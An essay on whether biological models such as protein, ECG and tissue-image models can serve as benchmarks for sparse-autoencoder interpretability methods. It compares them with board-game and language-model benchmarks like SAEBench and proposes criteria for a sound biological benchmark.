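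## Using biology to test interpretability methods in general

Curated records, mutation scans and reporter assays give researchers many ways to check a feature's label. Some researchers therefore see biology as a way to test interpretability methods in general, including those meant mainly for language models. Interpretability research needs such tests because it has no agreed way to tell a good method from a bad one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures among the field's main problems and warns that narrow studies can lead to cherry-picked successes.

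Simon and Zou suggest that protein annotations could help test interpretability methods, much as researchers can compare features with the known state of the board in chess and Othello. Kendiukhov (2026) goes further and calls biological models arguably the best real testbed available, because biology has decades of established facts to check against and language mostly doesn't.

### The case for biology

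Biology has large, ready-made vocabularies of concepts. Protein studies score features against hundreds or thousands of them, while one standard test for language-model features uses only five labelled datasets.

Experiments can also settle disputes about a feature's label. If two researchers disagree over whether a protein feature marks a catalytic residue, a biochemist can mutate the residue and measure the protein's activity. Researchers who disagree over whether a language-model feature represents sarcasm or rudeness can collect more examples, but they still rely on people's judgement.

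Toy networks also have known answers, but they are used only to test interpretability methods. Biologists use protein models in their work, and these models learn from natural data with rare, correlated properties. Their features can also lead to discoveries, as when InterPLM's Nudix feature pointed to a missing annotation that another database supported. A chess model's features can't reveal new facts about where the pieces are, because the board position is already fully known.

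Biology can also test links between features. Liu and colleagues traced how named concepts in ESMFold's trunk influence one another, and known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links. This percentage should be compared with the one expected by chance, because many pairs of protein concepts are related in some way.

### Objections and replies

An annotation describes a protein, while a feature is supposed to describe a variable inside the model. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls this gap a fundamental limitation of using interpretability for scientific discovery. The gap also affects tests of interpretability methods, because the model's variables may not match the categories people use in annotations.

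In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that features in models trained on board games usually track whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour. Suppose a feature is active whenever a certain Othello square holds one of that player's discs, and a researcher scores it against the label "black disc". If each colour moves half the time and holds the square half the time, the feature has a precision and recall of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.5. A feature that is always on would score higher, at 0.67, even though the first feature tracks the square perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by using only positions where White was about to move, but this kind of fix depends on knowing the model's conventions, and researchers rarely know which ones a protein model uses.

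A linear probe offers a partial answer. If a probe can't find a concept either, the concept is a poor test of the dictionary. Let *P*(*c*) be the probe's F1 for concept *c*, and *F*(*i*, *c*) that of feature *i*. The share of findable concepts that the dictionary recovers is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\#\{\,c : P(c) > 0.5 \text{ and } \max_i F(i,c) > 0.5\,\}}{\#\{\,c : P(c) > 0.5\,\}}$$

If a probe finds 250 of 400 concepts and the dictionary covers 150 of those, recovery is 60%, although the dictionary covers only 37.5% of the full list. The probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers still need to switch features off to learn whether the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that a mechanism found in a model is a hypothesis about the outside world, so a biological claim based on it needs its own evidence.

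Another objection is that few people can interpret the results. Anyone can see that a feature responds to city names, but recognising a glycosyltransferase takes training, and Simon and Zou concede that this makes evaluation harder than in language or vision. Scoring features against a database avoids much of the problem, since its curators have already supplied the expertise. Features that match nothing in the database still need an expert. Language models can help, as with the 16,384 ESMC descriptions, but someone has to measure their error rate. Jedryszek and Crook also note that not every research group can afford to run a language model over every feature.

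Uneven coverage in annotation vocabularies is less of a problem for comparing methods than for judging a single feature, because all the methods face the same gaps. But the comparison is unfair if one method finds more features for poorly annotated protein families, so researchers still need to check a sample of each method's false positives.

A more serious limitation is that protein and DNA models have no users, instructions or conversations. A language model may represent what a user wants, whether a statement is true or what purpose a text serves, and Swiss-Prot has no comparable annotations. A method could find every zinc finger in ESM-2 and still miss such concepts. Defenders of biological tests can reply that superposition, splitting and absorption are general problems that biology can test. That is a good reason to try a successful method on language models, but not evidence that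 it will find abstract concepts in them.

Some biological models may also have learned little for interpretability methods to find. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, and Kendiukhov found little regulatory logic in Geneformer and scGPT. A method that finds no regulatory features in such a model may be working correctly.

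Finally, developers who tune a method to score well on Swiss-Prot may end up with a detector of protein families. Some tuning already happens, since Simon and Zou chose dictionaries by their agreement with Swiss-Prot and *ProtSAE* trains on annotations directly. Holding out whole protein families and concept categories would expose much of this problem. The test also needs proteins like haptoglobin, which belongs to trypsin's family but doesn't cut other proteins.

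### How biology compares with other test domains

| Domain | Source of the right answers | Gaps in the answers | Changing one property at a time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins and genomes | Curators and experiments | Many, and uneven | Easy to edit, but one mutation can affect several properties | Shared ancestry |
| Board games | Rules of the game | None for the chosen properties | Possible within legal positions | Small models of a narrow world |
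| Language-model benchmarks | Labelled texts and other language models | Most concepts have no labels | Possible by rewriting, but wording and meaning change together | Noisy scores |
| Annotated images | People's descriptions | Only listed attributes count | Needs image editing and checks by hand | Small vocabularies |
| Heart signals | Measurements of the waveform | Few for standard measurements | Possible in principle by editing the waveform | Narrow range of concepts |

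### Board games

Karvonen and colleagues used two small language models, one trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games. The models received only lists of moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the board state from both models' activations. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game.

The coverage score is the mean F1 of the best feature for each board property, such as "a knight on f3". A second score, reconstruction, measures how much of the board the features recover together. It uses every feature that had a precision of at least 0.95 for some property in 1,000 games, then tests their combined predictions on 1,000 new games.

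| Score | Linear probe | Dictionary on the trained model | Dictionary on a model with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The near-perfect probe shows that the models represent the board, so low coverage must come from the dictionary or the rule for scoring it. This makes the results much easier to interpret than most biological ones. The difference between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features detect a piece only in certain configurations. Each has high precision and low recall, but together they recover most of the board. A protein benchmark that scores only the best single feature could similarly give too low a score to a dictionary that divides a domain among several features.

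Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good by the standard measures of reconstruction error and sparsity, but the larger ones had better coverage of the biological labels. Some of this gain may come from having twice as many candidate features for each property, so the comparison needs random dictionaries of both sizes as baselines.

### SAEBench and its reliability

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used benchmark for dictionaries trained on language models, combines eight measures. It evaluated more than 200 dictionaries of seven types, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Some measures test whether a few features can identify a labelled concept. Others test whether switching features off or swapping their values changes only the intended concept. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight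 measures, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries.

Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, later audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit repeated each measure with new random seeds, tracked scores during training and, where possible, compared them with known answers in synthetic data.

Two measures failed badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off features can remove an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession. In the synthetic test, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the features for one class harms only that class's classifier. At its usual setting, the TPP score barely correlated with how closely a dictionary matched the true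 directions. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as training went on, wrongly suggesting that untrained dictionaries were better.

SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka led, so its advantage is less certain than it first appeared. The audit also found that benchmarks separate similar dictionaries poorly. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four very different dictionaries but only 0.08 for four variants of Matryoshka.

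The most reliable measure uses small classifiers trained on 113 datasets instead of the original five. This is encouraging for biology, which already has hundreds of labelled concepts. But many of them overlap or occur in the same protein families, so 400 Swiss-Prot concepts provide less information than 400 independent datasets would.

### Images with one attribute changed

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that match an annotation respond to the annotated property itself. They started with photographs labeled with a bird's attributes or the objects in a scene. They then used an image-editing model to change one attribute, such as making a plain breast spotted, or to remove one kind of object. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

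They matched each attribute with up to three features. The procedure picks the best-matching feature, sets aside the examples it explains, and looks for a feature that matches the rest. It stops when another feature no longer improves F1. The edited images then give a second score:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Each Δ is the average change in whether any feature matched to the added or removed attribute is active. If at least one feature for "spotted breast" is active in 10% of images before the edit and 70% after it, Δ_add is 0.6. If the share for "plain breast" falls from 80% to 30%, Δ_rem is −0.5 and the score is 1.1.

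Both the matching score and TAPAScore clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Three measures from earlier work did not consistently do this, and the untrained autoencoder scored higher on one of them. The two new scores did not always agree, however. On bird photographs, the matching score rose with the size of the TopK dictionary up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. On scenes with several objects, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features.

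This matters for biology because nearly all feature studies rely on matching scores. Klotz and colleagues also found that an untrained dictionary's matching score rises with its size, so they subtract that score before comparing dictionaries, which a protein benchmark could also do.

Proteins are easier to edit than photographs. Replacing one residue, trypsin's catalytic serine, with alanine destroys most of the enzyme's activity but leaves it in the same protein family. A feature for the family should stay active, while a feature for protein-cutting activity should weaken. If the second feature does weaken, the researcher still has to change other serines in the same protein to rule out that it simply detects serine.

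### Heart signals and tissue images

Duan (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, used autoencoders to compare models rather than the autoencoders themselves. The study trained 450 autoencoders on six models of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Settings were matched across models, with five depths, five dictionary sizes and three random seeds for each. For each of 49 clinical concepts, such as heart rate, Duan chose the most strongly correlated feature on training data and tested it on other patients.

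HuBERT-ECG had the activations that were easiest to reconstruct, but it ranked fifth of the six models for how well single features tracked the clinical measurements, where ECG-JEPA ranked first. The rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.09. The same models led on each score in a second collection of 100,000 recordings. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary will contain recognisable features, at least when comparing these models.

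The learned features also beat the average of 20 matched random dictionaries by 0.034 to 0.088 in correlation. However, changing the sparsity rule changed the models' ranking on concept coverage more than their ranking on reconstruction. Researchers using a biological benchmark should test more than one level of sparsity before concluding which model is best.

*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) compares models of tissue images by testing whether each has a sparse unit that tracks a cell's identity. The benchmark uses no human labels, so it depends less on what annotators chose to record.

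### Do rankings transfer to language models?

If biology is a good testbed for language-model methods, the methods that do best on biological models should also do best on language models. No published study appears to have ranked the same methods in both domains. Karvonen and colleagues suggest extending *SAEBench* to biology, but their results cover only language.

The nearest evidence concerns Matryoshka dictionaries. Parsan and colleagues found that Matryoshka and TopK tied on Swiss-Prot coverage with ESM2-3B. With ESM-2 8M, Matryoshka covered fewer concepts and had about a third as many matching feature-concept pairs (287 against 844). The closest equivalent for language models is probably a test of how well a single feature identifies a labelled concept. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports accuracies on this test of 0.768 for Matryoshka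 and 0.767 for BatchTopK.

So neither domain shows a clear Matryoshka advantage in finding concepts, at least in the larger protein model. But two ties are weak evidence that results transfer between domains. *SAEBench* found that Matryoshka's main advantage was keeping concepts separate, which Swiss-Prot coverage doesn't measure. In Klotz and colleagues' test with edited scenes, Matryoshka scored lower overall than the other types, so its ranking may depend on the domain or the measure.

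A proper test needs more methods. Two methods will be in the same order in both domains half the time by chance. Four will match completely once in 24 times, and seven once in 5,040. It also needs reliable scores. If *R*_b and *R*_l are the correlations between repeated runs of the benchmark in biology and language, the expected correlation between domains is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_b R_l}$$

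If both benchmarks have a reliability of 0.5, even perfect transfer would produce a correlation of only 0.5. Results should also be compared with the agreement between two language models, because rankings don't always transfer even between those. For example, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR appeared in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M.

### A fault that biology exposed

There is better evidence that explanations for a method's failure can transfer. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the same settings left almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on the structure predictor AlphaFold3. They traced much of the difference to one ratio:

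$$\gamma = \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|}{\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|}$$

Here **μ** is the average activation vector and **σ** holds the standard deviation of each entry. When γ is high, every input contains nearly the same large vector. A feature whose encoder points away from that vector receives a negative signal on every input, so it never activates and can't learn. With 100,000 inputs, the predicted share of such features at the start of training is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.001% when γ is 1 and 39% when γ is 15, which is roughly AlphaFold3's γ. Competition between features in a TopK autoencoder raises the share, to about 98% if 64 of 8,192 features can be active.

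Across 454 combinations of model and layer, drawn from models of language, vision, proteins and genomes, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that were dead at the start in TopK autoencoders. Subtracting the average activation before training reduced this share from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On the protein model ESM3, a dictionary trained with this correction recovered more biological concepts than an uncorrected one four times as large.

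A researcher who tested only language models could easily have missed this problem, because Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries with no dead features on every language model they tried. Rankings of methods also may not transfer between models, because a common remedy, an extra loss term that revives dead features, helps when γ is moderate but not when it is high. A method that works well on GPT-2 can therefore fail on AlphaFold3. Measuring γ before training helps predict whether a method will work.

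### Criteria for a sound biological benchmark

A benchmark that meets the following criteria would avoid most of these problems:

1. The model performs its own task well, and a linear probe can find the concepts in its activations.
2. All methods use the same model, layer, dictionary size, sparsity levels and training data. Training data matters because changing it alone clearly raised Kendiukhov's measure of biological coherence.
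3. Developers tune their methods on one set of protein families and concepts, and the benchmark scores them on another.
4. Scores give each family equal weight, and the test includes relatives that have lost the function and unrelated proteins that share it.
5. The benchmark scores both single features and small groups, and subtracts what a random baseline of the same size achieves.
6. Edited sequences test whether matched features respond when a property disappears, with experiments to confirm that the edit removed it.
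7. Some of the answers come from measurements or later annotations that developers couldn't have seen.
8. The benchmark passes its own tests. Repeated runs agree, scores improve with training, and a perfect dictionary ranks first on synthetic data with planted patterns.

Researchers can check the last criterion before comparing any methods. If three training runs of the same methods each rank a different method first, as happened with several *SAEBench* measures, the benchmark needs more concepts or more runs before its ranking is reliable.
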